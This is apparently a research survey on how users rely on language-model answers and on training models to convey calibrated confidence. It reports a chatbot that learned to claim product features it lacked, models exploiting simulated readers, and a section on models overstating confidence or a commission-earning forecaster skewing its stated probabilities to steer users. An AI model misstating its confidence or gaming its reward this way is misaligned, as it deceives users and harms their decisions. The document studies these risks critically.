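Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people work while using a chatbot. Their 77 participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4, to give a false ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false details about the trip, and to defend them if anyone objected. They measured overreliance in the article and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text, and in the ranking tasks as how much worse people did with the model than without it.

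The software logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and an algorithm grouped similar stretches of behaviour. Five patterns went with more or less overreliance:

- While planning the trip, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who kept fewer errors often began by reading the task itself, before they turned to the model.
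- In the ranking task, people who overrelied went back to the model for each item. Others read its answer once and then finished the ranking on their own.
- When summarizing, people who overrelied scrolled quickly and pasted long passages at the end, while others made small edits in particular places.
- Some people who overrelied paused for a long time, put further questions to the model, and then adopted its answer anyway.

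The last pattern matters most for the study of checking, because a researcher who counted these people's questions as checks would have recorded them as vigilant. They had doubts and acted on them, but they did so by questioning the source of the error, which had been instructed to stand by it.

The study is exploratory. The algorithm found 154 groups of behaviour, of which 18 were associated with clearly high or low overreliance, and the researchers interpreted these by hand. Copying is also linked to overreliance partly because of how overreliance was measured, since anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error into her itinerary has retained the error. Because the study didn't vary the model's expressed confidence, it can't show whether hedging would have changed these habits.

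### Half a million replies to chatbots

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence from real use. It uses conversations from 2023 to 2025, taken from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share publicly, and the paper uses those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to their release. The conversations yielded 489,283 pairs, each an answer and the user's next message.

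A language model, Qwen3-30B, sorted the replies. It first set aside those that didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs. It then gave each reply one of three labels:

- *Checking* means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* means disputing the answer or proposing a correction. A message that does both counts as challenging.
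- *Accepting* means carrying on without visibly doing either. The user doesn't have to express agreement.

A model labeled users as checking or challenging 28.7% of the answers and accepting the rest. One person, who couldn't see the model's labels, reviewed 200 examples of each type and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks or challenges the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

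Biswas and Lin then looked for features of the answers, such as hedging phrases, mostly by matching lists of expressions. For each feature they estimated a relative risk ratio, adjusted for the conversation's opening topic and purpose, the length of the answer, the model and how far the conversation has gone. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that users make 10% more checks per acceptance when the feature is present. For example, if they would otherwise check 12 answers for every 70 they accept, they check about 13 for every 70 when it is present.

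| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expressed confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Advice to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

(The ratio of 0.96 is compatible with no difference. The others are all statistically distinguishable from 1.)

Of the answer features studied, only uncertainty had a clearly different association with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. Users challenged confident-sounding answers slightly more often than other answers, so confident language doesn't simply keep people from objecting. Users checked answers that advised them to verify more often than answers that hedged, though that advice may appear mainly on topics where people would check anyway.

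Technical help is the only kind of task in which uncertainty clearly went with more checking relative to challenging. The ratio was 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging. Hedged answers drew about 1.3 percentage points more checks and 2.9 points fewer challenges, so users questioned them slightly less overall. One plausible reason is that users can contradict "this is caused by an outdated driver" but have nothing to contradict in "this might be caused by an outdated driver". When people were seeking information, hedged answers drew more checks and more challenges, by less than a point each.

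All the features together predicted users' replies poorly, with an average AUC of 0.551 across the three kinds of reply on held-out conversations, where 0.5 is chance. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation did better, at 0.592. Combining them with the features raised the AUC to only 0.621.

The conversation a reply came from mattered more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this reflects differences between conversations rather than one doubt leading to another. This fits what Yazan and colleagues found about people who always or never check, although users in sceptical conversations may also have been responding to a model that kept making mistakes.

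### What the conversation records leave out

Biswas and Lin did not know whether the answers were right, so they could not tell checks on wrong answers from checks on right ones. A 10% increase in checking could therefore be an improvement or a waste of time.

The records also leave out what users do outside the chat. If a user looks up a hedged answer elsewhere and returns with her next question, her reply counts as accepting the answer. If she never returns, there is no pair of answer and reply to count. The most careful users may therefore be among those who appear to accept everything or who are missing from the data. Conversely, a user who asks "Are you sure?" has checked only with the model, as the hesitant participants did in the study with planted errors.

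The records also don't show whether hedges caused any of the replies. Models presumably hedge more on difficult questions, and users may check answers to difficult questions whatever the wording, which would make hedges look more effective than they are. The adjustments for topic can't remove this bias, because they use seven broad categories and only the first message of each conversation. Errors in detecting hedges probably make hedges look less effective than they are. In a small audit, only 72% of the passages that the software flagged as uncertain expressed uncertainty, and even a real hedge may concern a minor detail of a long answer. The true effect of a prominent hedge could therefore be larger or smaller than 10%.

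Both collections also contain unusual users, who either published their conversations or agreed to let researchers have them.

### Acceptance of code suggestions

Programming tools seem to offer better field data because they show whether the user accepts each suggestion, though a user can accept a suggestion without relying on it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), programmers accepted 27% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading, since users can delete or heavily rewrite a suggestion afterwards. Under the stricter measure it proposes, users accepted 49.1% of that tool's suggestions. A programmer may even accept code in order to check it by running it.

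Other circumstances also affect acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions usually followed longer pauses after the previous suggestion, perhaps because programmers then had time to consider them. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) points out that the software can't observe what the programmer is doing or thinking, and that acceptance may depend on more than the suggestion and the surrounding code.

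To find out whether programmers respond well to a model's confidence, researchers would need to know how often programmers accepted code at each level of confidence they saw, and whether that code worked. Programming is a promising area for collecting this data because automated tests can often check whether code works with little effort.

### How large is the effect of hedging?

Hedging can increase users' scrutiny of answers in both laboratory and field studies, but the size of the effect varies. Among people who saw first-person hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the odds of a reported web search were about 1.7 times as high for hedged answers as for plain ones. In the real conversations, the ratio for checking was 1.10. In the reliance game, reliance differed by 85 percentage points between certain and hedged wording.

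These studies measured different things, which explains part of the gap. Kim and colleagues counted searches outside the chat, which conversation records don't capture. They also put hedges at the start of short answers to yes-or-no questions, where they were hard to miss. Players of the reliance game had little to judge an answer by except its wording, while real users know what they asked, often know something about the subject, and can see whether the answer makes sense. A hedge should influence users less when they have more of this other information.

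But not every experiment found a large effect. The large experiment with screenshots found tiny effects of confidence on people's ratings, and in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, an uncertainty score for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement or checking. The big effects come from experiments that made the hedge hard to miss and gave people few other clues. In everyday conversations, a hedge probably has a small average effect on what users say next. Its effect on what they do outside the chat is unknown and could be much larger.

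### Data for measuring action-based calibration in use

A developer who wanted to compute action-based calibration for a deployed model would need the same records as an experimenter, and chat logs supply only the displayed confidence and part of the user's response. Suppose the taxpayer's model has many users with her payoffs, that a reliable check costs each of them $40, and that the developer knows what they did with the recommendations:

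| Stated confidence and accuracy | Claimed | Checked | Dropped | Average earned | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 20% | 10% | $52 | $60 (claim) | $8 |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | −$24 | $20 (check) | $44 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet users lose an average of $26 per recommendation if the two kinds are equally common. About three quarters of the loss comes from people who claim the 60% deductions without checking. The developer would know from this that the problem is how users respond to moderate confidence, and that lowering everyone's trust would be a poor remedy.

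The table assumes that within each row, users claim, check and drop right and wrong recommendations at the same rates. If they mostly drop the wrong ones, they do better than the table shows. The developer therefore has to link each user's action to whether that recommendation was right, rather than multiply two averages.

Correctness is the hardest part to measure, because experts would have to grade a random sample of answers or the developer would have to wait for outcomes such as failed tests or rejected tax claims. Users' complaints can't replace this work, since people presumably complain mostly about errors they have noticed. Benchmark scores are also a poor substitute. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, recommends estimating the probability that each step is right from deployment logs or field studies, because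 benchmarks can be too optimistic.

To record what users do outside the chat, the developer could ask a sample of them to install a browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used, which let people see and delete the web addresses it recorded. Someone would also have to ask users how much an error would harm them and how long a check takes. A category such as "medical" is too broad to show this, because it covers both questions asked out of curiosity and decisions about tonight's dose.

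To learn whether a hedge changes what users do, a developer would have to show it on a random half of the answers for which the model has the same internal confidence. This would separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question, which passively collected conversations can't do reliably, however many there are. It would also withhold a warning from some users who might have needed it, so the trial would probably have to exclude high-stakes questions, where the effect of a hedge matters most.

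## Training models on how readers respond

A developer who knows how readers respond to a model's wording can also train the model on those responses. Two papers began this work in 2024. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues) rewards a model according to the forecasts readers make from its text. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal) rewards it when a listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Training takes tens of thousands of responses, so both used language models as readers and people only for a final test.

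### Calibration relative to a reader

Band and colleagues start from how people use long answers. A doctor reads a clinical note that a model has written, and later has to decide what is wrong with the patient. From the question x and the text z, she forms a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. The model is linguistically calibrated for her if her forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version of the definition,

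P(her top answer is right | she gives it probability β) = β, for every β.

People take a word like "likely" to mean different probabilities, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

The definition also covers texts with no single answer to attach a percentage to. A paragraph with ten claims is relevant to many questions, and each can test what a reader learned from it.

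Ideally, Band and colleagues would reward the model for the results of readers' actual decisions, but that would require tracing what each reader learned to a later choice and its outcome. They reward good forecasts instead, reasoning that calibrated forecasts support good decisions.

### Two stages of training

The first stage, summary distillation, teaches the model to express confidence at all. The model, Llama 2 7B, writes eight paragraphs in response to the same request. Claude 2 then merges them into one paragraph, with statements of confidence based on how many of the eight made each claim. Band and colleagues train Llama on 10,000 such summaries, with no reader involved yet.

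The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes texts, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write texts like the high-scoring ones:

1. Claude turns a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Llama writes the paragraph.
3. A surrogate reader, made of two small models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts, lists the possible answers in the paragraph and gives each a probability.
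4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer.

One of the questions asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. Suppose the model is unsure whether the answer is *Treasure Island* or *Kidnapped*, and has two candidate texts. The plain text names *Treasure Island*, while the hedged text gives *Treasure Island* a 60% chance and *Kidnapped* 40%.

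| Text | Reader's forecast | Reward if *Treasure Island* is right | Reward if *Kidnapped* is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% / 0% | 0 | −9.21 |
| Hedged | 60% / 40% | −0.51 | −0.92 |

(The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the training counts a probability of zero as 0.0001.)

The answer is *Treasure Island*, so the plain text scores higher on this question. But if the model faces many such questions and its first choice is right 60% of the time, plain texts average 0.4 × −9.21 = −3.68 and hedged ones average −0.67. The plain text does better than this hedged one only when the first choice is right more than about 94% of the time. Because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, the best text leads the reader to the true probabilities. A model that knows enough to tell the two books apart also gets a higher reward, because it needs to hedge less.

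The full reward includes two penalties. One applies if the surrogate's probabilities don't add up to 100%. The other keeps the model close to its first-stage version, so it doesn't learn to exploit the surrogate's mistakes.

### Results with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues measure success by reader ECE, which is ordinary ECE applied to the probability a reader gives her top answer. They mainly compare against a Llama 2 7B that they trained only to be correct. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then reader ECE.

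| Test | Trained only to be correct | After summary distillation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Biographies, simulated reader | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

With human readers, the full training reduced reader ECE by 0.288 without lowering accuracy. But the first stage, which doesn't use a reader, accounts for about five sixths of that reduction, and the confidence intervals for the two stages overlap slightly. The baseline is also weak, because the model trained only to be correct doesn't express doubt. A literal reader therefore takes every answer as certain, and reader ECE equals the error rate.

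The biographies are a harder test, because Llama hadn't trained on them and the evaluation covers every factual claim in the text. Reader ECE fell by more than half but was still 0.266, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 27 percentage points on average. Band and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose partly because the trained models made less precise claims, which are easier to get right. On biomedical questions, training reduced reader ECE from 0.620 to 0.342, measured with a simulated reader.

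The human readers were not much like ordinary users. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew and take the paragraphs literally, showed them the correct answer, and asked them to record how confident the text was in its top answer and whether that answer was right. Of 117 workers who took a first test, 15 reached the main task, and the researchers then dropped five whose readings had diverged from Claude's. Even among the remaining ten, the correlation with Claude's reading of the confidence was only 0.63. The experiment shows that careful people can extract the model's confidence from its text. It doesn't show whether a user who skims the text would make a good forecast from it.

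### A speaker and a listener

LACIE uses a simpler response, acceptance or rejection. A "speaker", Mistral-7B, writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A "listener", also Mistral-7B, gives the probability that it would accept each answer. An answer counts as accepted if this probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data.

The listener is supposed to judge how sure the speaker sounds, as someone who didn't know the answer would. But Mistral had trouble ignoring its own trivia knowledge when prompted to do so. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replace the answer in the text with a marker. The listener sees that the speaker is confident about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and why, but not which month the speaker named.

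The training then compares pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely. From best to worst, the order is:

- a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects (equally good)
- a right answer that it rejects
- a wrong answer that it accepts.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested LACIE on three base models, which haven't had the usual training as assistants. The listener's AUROC rose by 20.7 points on average, and its calibration error fell by 7.8 points. Training the same models only to prefer right answers, without a listener, gave an AUROC 13.3 points lower than LACIE did, so the listener seems to help. But it made little difference for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where training on correctness alone gave an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.11, against 0.72 and 0.12 with LACIE.

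The base models also declined far more questions after training. The share they left unanswered rose from 1–13% to 25–35%. The calibration error excludes these questions. Declining was mostly sensible, since the untrained Mistral was much less accurate on the questions that the trained version declined.

For the human test, five people accepted or rejected answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions to which people already knew the answer. The published counts give these acceptance rates:

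| Speaker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 points |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 points |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so they were telling the two apart, not just being more suspicious. The effect is large, but with only 37 right answers in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate increase in wrongly rejected answers. If the test included "I don't know" replies, some of the rejections were also very easy.

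The trained speaker could also be rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may not want a rude teammate.

### Which users each method serves

The scoring rule affects which users' thresholds count most. The Brier score weights them all equally, but for a question with two possible answers, the logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Band and colleagues' reward therefore encourages a model to distinguish 95% from 99%, which matters to someone asking about a drug interaction.

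LACIE's order of preference fits the taxpayer because accepting a wrong answer is worse for her than rejecting a right one. But everyone with a threshold above 50% has the same order, so the training treats a user who needs 55% certainty the same as one who needs 99%. Anyone with a threshold below 50% would swap the last two outcomes, because for them rejecting a right answer is worse. The cutoff of 0.66 comes from the listener's median rather than from any user's threshold. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that other applications may need a different order.

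LACIE, however, addresses more of what makes an answer convincing than Band and colleagues' method does. Before LACIE training, the speaker model sometimes supported its answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the theatre. Band and colleagues' trained model relies heavily on percentages, which are easy for a surrogate reader to interpret.

Neither study tested decisions with real consequences. Both also excluded readers' own knowledge, one by telling them to ignore it and the other by dropping the questions they could answer. Real users often know something relevant, and a forecast that is calibrated on average can then mislead them.

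### Rewards for stated confidence, without a reader

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 base the reward directly on the model's stated confidence, without involving a reader. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) has a model give an answer and then a numerical confidence, and scores the confidence with a logarithmic rule.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains the answer and the confidence together. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p and the model says so, its average reward is

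p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best to give its most likely answer and state its true confidence. The choice of scoring rule matters here. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would average about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The paper proves that the combination works for scoring rules that are both proper and bounded, which the logarithmic one isn't. (*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem because the answer is already fixed when the model states its confidence. Band and colleagues avoid it because their reward depends on the probability of the correct answer.)

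*LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the confidence stated in long factual texts, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier-score reward to a model's confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. These methods need only a way to check facts, which makes them much cheaper than collecting readers' responses. Their weakness is that well-calibrated numbers improve only some users' decisions, as seen in the experiments with numerical confidence.

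*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes slightly more account of the reader. It measures how consistently a model makes a claim across repeated answers, and trains the model to add a hedging phrase that matches that consistency. The phrases come from a table based on earlier research into how people interpret them, so the training assumes a fixed, average reader. A claim that the model repeats consistently gets a confident phrase even if it is wrong.

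*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to choose the action that follows from their own stated probability and the payoffs in the prompt. The model makes the decision, so this doesn't measure what readers do. But the training includes payoffs with thresholds from 9% to 91%, and methods that train on readers' decisions could use the same range.

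### Simulated readers after 2024

Other researchers used a language model to simulate the reader. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) presents a method for systems that look up documents before answering. The method aims to choose documents that lead the simulated reader to well-calibrated decisions.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's answers, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. Several language models read an answer and estimate how likely it sounds. A correction learned from past answers then adjusts the average estimate to match how often such answers are right. The system looks up hedging phrases with about the same average and amount of disagreement between readers, and another model works them into the answer. Tracking disagreement is a good idea,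 because a phrase that everyone takes to mean 70% is more useful than one that half of readers take to mean 50% and the other half 90%.

Across five models and three sets of questions, this method improved calibration by up to 58%. Language models judged how confident the answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 66% in a new measure, Faithfulness Divergence, but it is not a proper scoring rule. For example, when readers agree closely about what a phrase means, an answer that is right 90% of the time gets the best average score if it sounds only 75% sure.

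*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards training models on the consequences of users' decisions. A simulated shopper wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the features of three products, and the shopper has to rely on what it says. The shopper buys one or none, and a language model simulates the outcome. The shopper rates the chatbot only after seeing that outcome, and the chatbot is trained on those ratings.

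To check the results, Liang and colleagues score each purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Buying therefore scores better on average than not buying only if the chance that the product is suitable is above 50% for a product at the cheapest suitable price, or 67% for one at twice that price. When shoppers rated the chatbot before learning the outcome, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. When they rated it after seeing simulated outcomes, the average score ended above zero. In an online study with people, training with simulated outcomes also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction. This method penalizes advice that people regret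 following, but it doesn't require the chatbot to give calibrated confidence.

### Whether simulated readers respond as people do

All of these methods depend on the simulated reader being a fair substitute for a human one. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* by giving language models the part of the reliance game that varied the subject. For college mathematics, people had relied on 90% of the phrases expressing certainty and 15% of the hedging phrases. Mistral 7B relied on 10% and 0%, respectively, and Phi 3.5 on 95% and 83%.

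Larger models did better when asked differently, but even the closest was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference. Wang and Hu had to guess which phrase went with which question in the original game. Most of the models are from 2024, so newer ones may be better substitutes.

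These errors matter more for some methods than for others. Qwen 72B, one of the larger models, put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87), but its reliance rates were off by 31 points on average. A model like that might still work as the listener in LACIE, which only uses whether an answer sounds more convincing than the median, but a logarithmic reward for forecasts requires accurate percentages.

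### Training on human decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the simulated reader on people's decisions. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a short text. With each text, they saw a language model's hints about what to look for, but not the model's verdict. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

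The researchers used these judgments to fit a simulator that predicts what share of people will say "AI" after seeing a given text and set of hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write hints that would lead more people to the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of the predicted share who answer correctly. Given two sets of hints for the same text, the simulator correctly predicted which had worked better only 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

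In a randomized test with 1,277 participants and new texts, people with the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text. None of the other methods, which included training on people's preferences between hints and training on the model's own accuracy, did better than 55.2%. In a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress, the trained hints raised accuracy from 50.7% with the speech alone to 61.7%.

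The 55.2% came from an otherwise identical version whose simulator was trained on a language model's judgments instead of people's. With the original hints, that language model was right 76.4% of the time, presumably because it could recognize AI text without any help. LACIE tried to solve this problem by removing the answer. Replacing people's judgments with the language model's lowered the result by more than 8 percentage points, which is the best evidence so far that human data are worth collecting.

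The logarithmic reward may make the method less effective when the model is unsure. If a text is 60% likely to be by an AI, everyone should say "AI", and they will be right 60% of the time on average. But the average reward is highest when only 60% of people say "AI", which lowers the share of right answers to 52%. This is the same mistake as acting on a random 70% of the answers that are 70% likely to be right. Shu and colleagues recommend comparing their reward with one that uses the predicted share instead of its logarithm.

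The volunteers also had nothing at stake, and the reward treats both kinds of error as equally bad. No group saw the model's own verdict. The model seems to be much better at the task than people, so people who copied its verdict might well have beaten 63.8%. Showing some people the verdict with a calibrated probability would test whether the trained hints work better than giving people the verdict directly.

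## Arguments over users' decisions as an alignment target

Shu and colleagues showed that training a model on people's decisions can improve those decisions. It is less clear whether developers should adopt this as a general target. The main argument in favour is that wrong answers do most of their harm through the decisions people base on them. One objection is that if people respond badly to honestly stated confidence, the target rewards the model for misstating it. Another is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good decision for people with very different stakes.

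### Why decisions are an attractive target

A wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had invented. Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database. The number of incidents involving overreliance grew as AI spread, and their share of all incidents has not fallen over the past decade. The database covers only reported failures, so it can't show how often people lost out by ignoring good answers.

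Checking a model's text against an answer key doesn't measure how users respond to the text. In the reliance game, for example, players treated the same phrase differently depending on which agent used it. A target based on users' decisions automatically covers tone, length, layout and context, because all of them affect what people do.

An alignment target based on users' decisions leaves out some harms. An upsetting reply can hurt someone who never acts on it. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that people who let a model think for them may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves. A user who correctly accepts a thousand answers gets a perfect score on every decision, even if by the end she can no longer recognize a bad answer.

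### Do human ratings reward overconfidence?

Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of responses. If raters like confident answers whether or not they are right, this training will push models towards overconfidence. A target based on users' decisions would counteract this.

There is decent evidence that people have this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined preference data used for training and found that raters were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. In the reliance game, more players wanted to play again with the confident agent than with the unconfident one. Training on what people prefer can harm them, as in Liang and colleagues' simulation, where training on shoppers' immediate ratings left them more satisfied but with worse purchases.

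Raters may have good reasons to prefer answers without hedges. A hedged answer is less useful than a plain one if both are right, and hedged answers are presumably wrong more often. So a bias against hedges in ordinary comparisons doesn't prove that raters would choose a confident wrong answer over an honest "I'm not sure".

It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence in current models this preference explains, although the preference itself is real. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination blames benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", which would encourage guessing even if raters didn't have this preference. In Sánchez's small test, GPT-5.6-sol was clearly overconfident, but Fable 5, in its top confidence band, was not. Both models have presumably had some training on preferences, so that training doesn't make overconfidence inevitable.

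### When exaggeration would help

Suppose the taxpayer subtracts 20 points from any percentage a chatbot gives her. When her calibrated model states 90% for a recommendation, she treats it as 70%, which is below her threshold of 75%, so she claims nothing. If the developer rewards the model for her earnings, the model will learn to state about 97% for the same recommendations. She then treats them as 77%, claims them, and makes $3,000. Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment with exaggerated advice suggests that overstating confidence in this way could work on real people, at least for a while.

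One defence of the 97% is that it brings her belief closer to the true figure of 90%, leaving her at 77% instead of 70%. Band and colleagues define calibration by what a reader concludes from the text, so the exaggeration is an improvement by their standard.

That defence is much stronger for words than for numbers. "Likely" has no meaning apart from how people understand it, so a model that switches to "very likely" because readers take "likely" to mean 66% is choosing the right word. But 97% has a definite meaning, and a model that says 97% when it estimates 90% misstates its own estimate, even if the effect is good.

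Giving a sincere probability isn't always enough for honesty either. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that when an expert gives a probability, most listeners assume that a well-understood procedure produced it. A client would feel deceived to learn that a financial adviser's estimate of a 0.05% risk of ruin was a guess, even a sincere one. Similarly, a model that states 90% may need to add whether it looked up the rule or is relying on general knowledge.

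The benefit of exaggeration also depends on users not finding out about it. If the taxpayer learns that the 97% recommendations are right only 90% of the time and subtracts another 7 points, she is back at 70%, and the model would now have to state 102%. If she instead learns what each number means in practice, as people did in Li and Steyvers' experiment, then 97% will work well, but an honest 90% would have worked just as well. Exaggeration therefore helps most where users get little feedback, and those users are also the least able to protect themselves if the model exaggerates for a worse reason.

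Other people may read the same number and take it literally. Someone who needs 95% certainty would then act on the 97% answers and lose money on average. Users who do notice the overconfidence may trust the model less on other subjects too, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment.

### One answer, many users

Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right. One reader has a threshold of 55% and another has a threshold of 95%, and for each of them the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one add up to $100. Acting on the answer earns the first reader $25 on average and costs the second $15. If the model can choose only between a phrase that makes both readers act and a phrase that makes neither act, a target that adds up their earnings will favour the first phrase, even though the second reader loses money on average. Stating 80% would let each reader make the right decision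 if both understood it, but the interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

Training on a wide range of thresholds reduces this problem. If readers take numbers literally and their thresholds are evenly spread, the target is equivalent to the Brier score, by Murphy's result, and training on decisions is the same as ordinary training for accurate confidence. The two differ only when readers don't take the numbers literally or the stakes are less varied, and the questions about honesty arise in those cases.

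The model could also ask each user what is at stake, then give everyone the same 80% confidence and tell them whether that is enough for their purposes. This seems much better than giving two people different confidence in the same answer because one needs more encouragement.

### Who chooses the payoffs

Most users never tell a chatbot how harmful an error would be to them, so a developer who trains on users' decisions has to choose numbers for that harm. Some of those choices are value judgments. A patient with a 30% chance of a bacterial infection might be better off taking an antibiotic, while everybody else would be slightly better off if she didn't, because antibiotic use promotes resistance. A reward based on her interests would train the model to word the same 30% differently than a reward based on society's interests would.

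Advocates of the target can reply that ordinary calibration scores also assume payoffs. The Brier score, for example, in effect assumes that as many users need 5% certainty as 95%, and hardly anyone chose it for that reason. This is a fair point, but a model trained with the Brier score still does best by stating its true probability even when the assumed payoffs are wrong, so a user with unusual stakes can apply her own threshold. If the model was instead trained to produce the right decision at a threshold of 75%, it may give her nothing she can use at 95%.

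### Users' mistakes and simulated readers

Some bad decisions are clearly not the model's fault. If the taxpayer reads "60%", understands it, and claims the deduction anyway because she likes taking risks, it seems odd to penalize the model.

Users' mistakes bias training only when they depend on the model's text. Reinforcement learning compares different texts for the same question, and a user who claims every tax deduction whatever the text says gives them all the same reward. Her mistakes add noise but don't push the model in any direction. But if people accept long answers more readily than short ones, the model will learn to write at length when it is probably right and briefly when it is probably wrong. That might help users, but length would be a strange way to communicate doubt.

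The objection is more serious for evaluation, because an absolute score mixes the user's failings with the model's. Guo and colleagues divide the loss into reliance loss and discrimination loss, which helps to locate the problem but not to determine whether the user or the model is at fault. A fairer test of the model is whether the same kind of user would have decided better with a different, equally truthful text.

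Simulated readers create another risk, because a model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator overestimates how much people trust an answer with a citation, the model can raise its reward by adding citations to answers that are probably right, without helping anyone. A model will presumably find more such errors if it is more capable or trains for longer. The only real safeguard is to test the result on new people. Shu and colleagues did this, and their trained hints clearly helped people, although their simulator often picked the worse of two sets of hints. This shows that a mediocre simulator can be good enough for one round of training, but it is weaker evidence about a model that trains against the same simulator for months.

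### A forecaster with its own interests

The arguments so far assume that the forecaster is meant to serve the user's interests, but a company might earn a commission when people act on its model's advice. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how much such a forecaster can gain if it must keep its calibration error below a fixed limit and users take its forecasts at face value.

Suppose a company earns a fee for every deduction the taxpayer claims. Of 100 possible deductions, 50 are 90% likely to be valid and 50 are 50% likely, and the company's model knows which are which. The taxpayer has the same payoffs as before and claims whenever the stated confidence is at least 75%. The company could have its model do any of the following:

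| Stated confidence | ECE | Deductions claimed | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 75% for the 50 good deductions and 30 of the doubtful ones, 50% for the other 20 | 0 | 80 | $0 |
| 75% for everything | 0.05 | 100 | −$2,000 |

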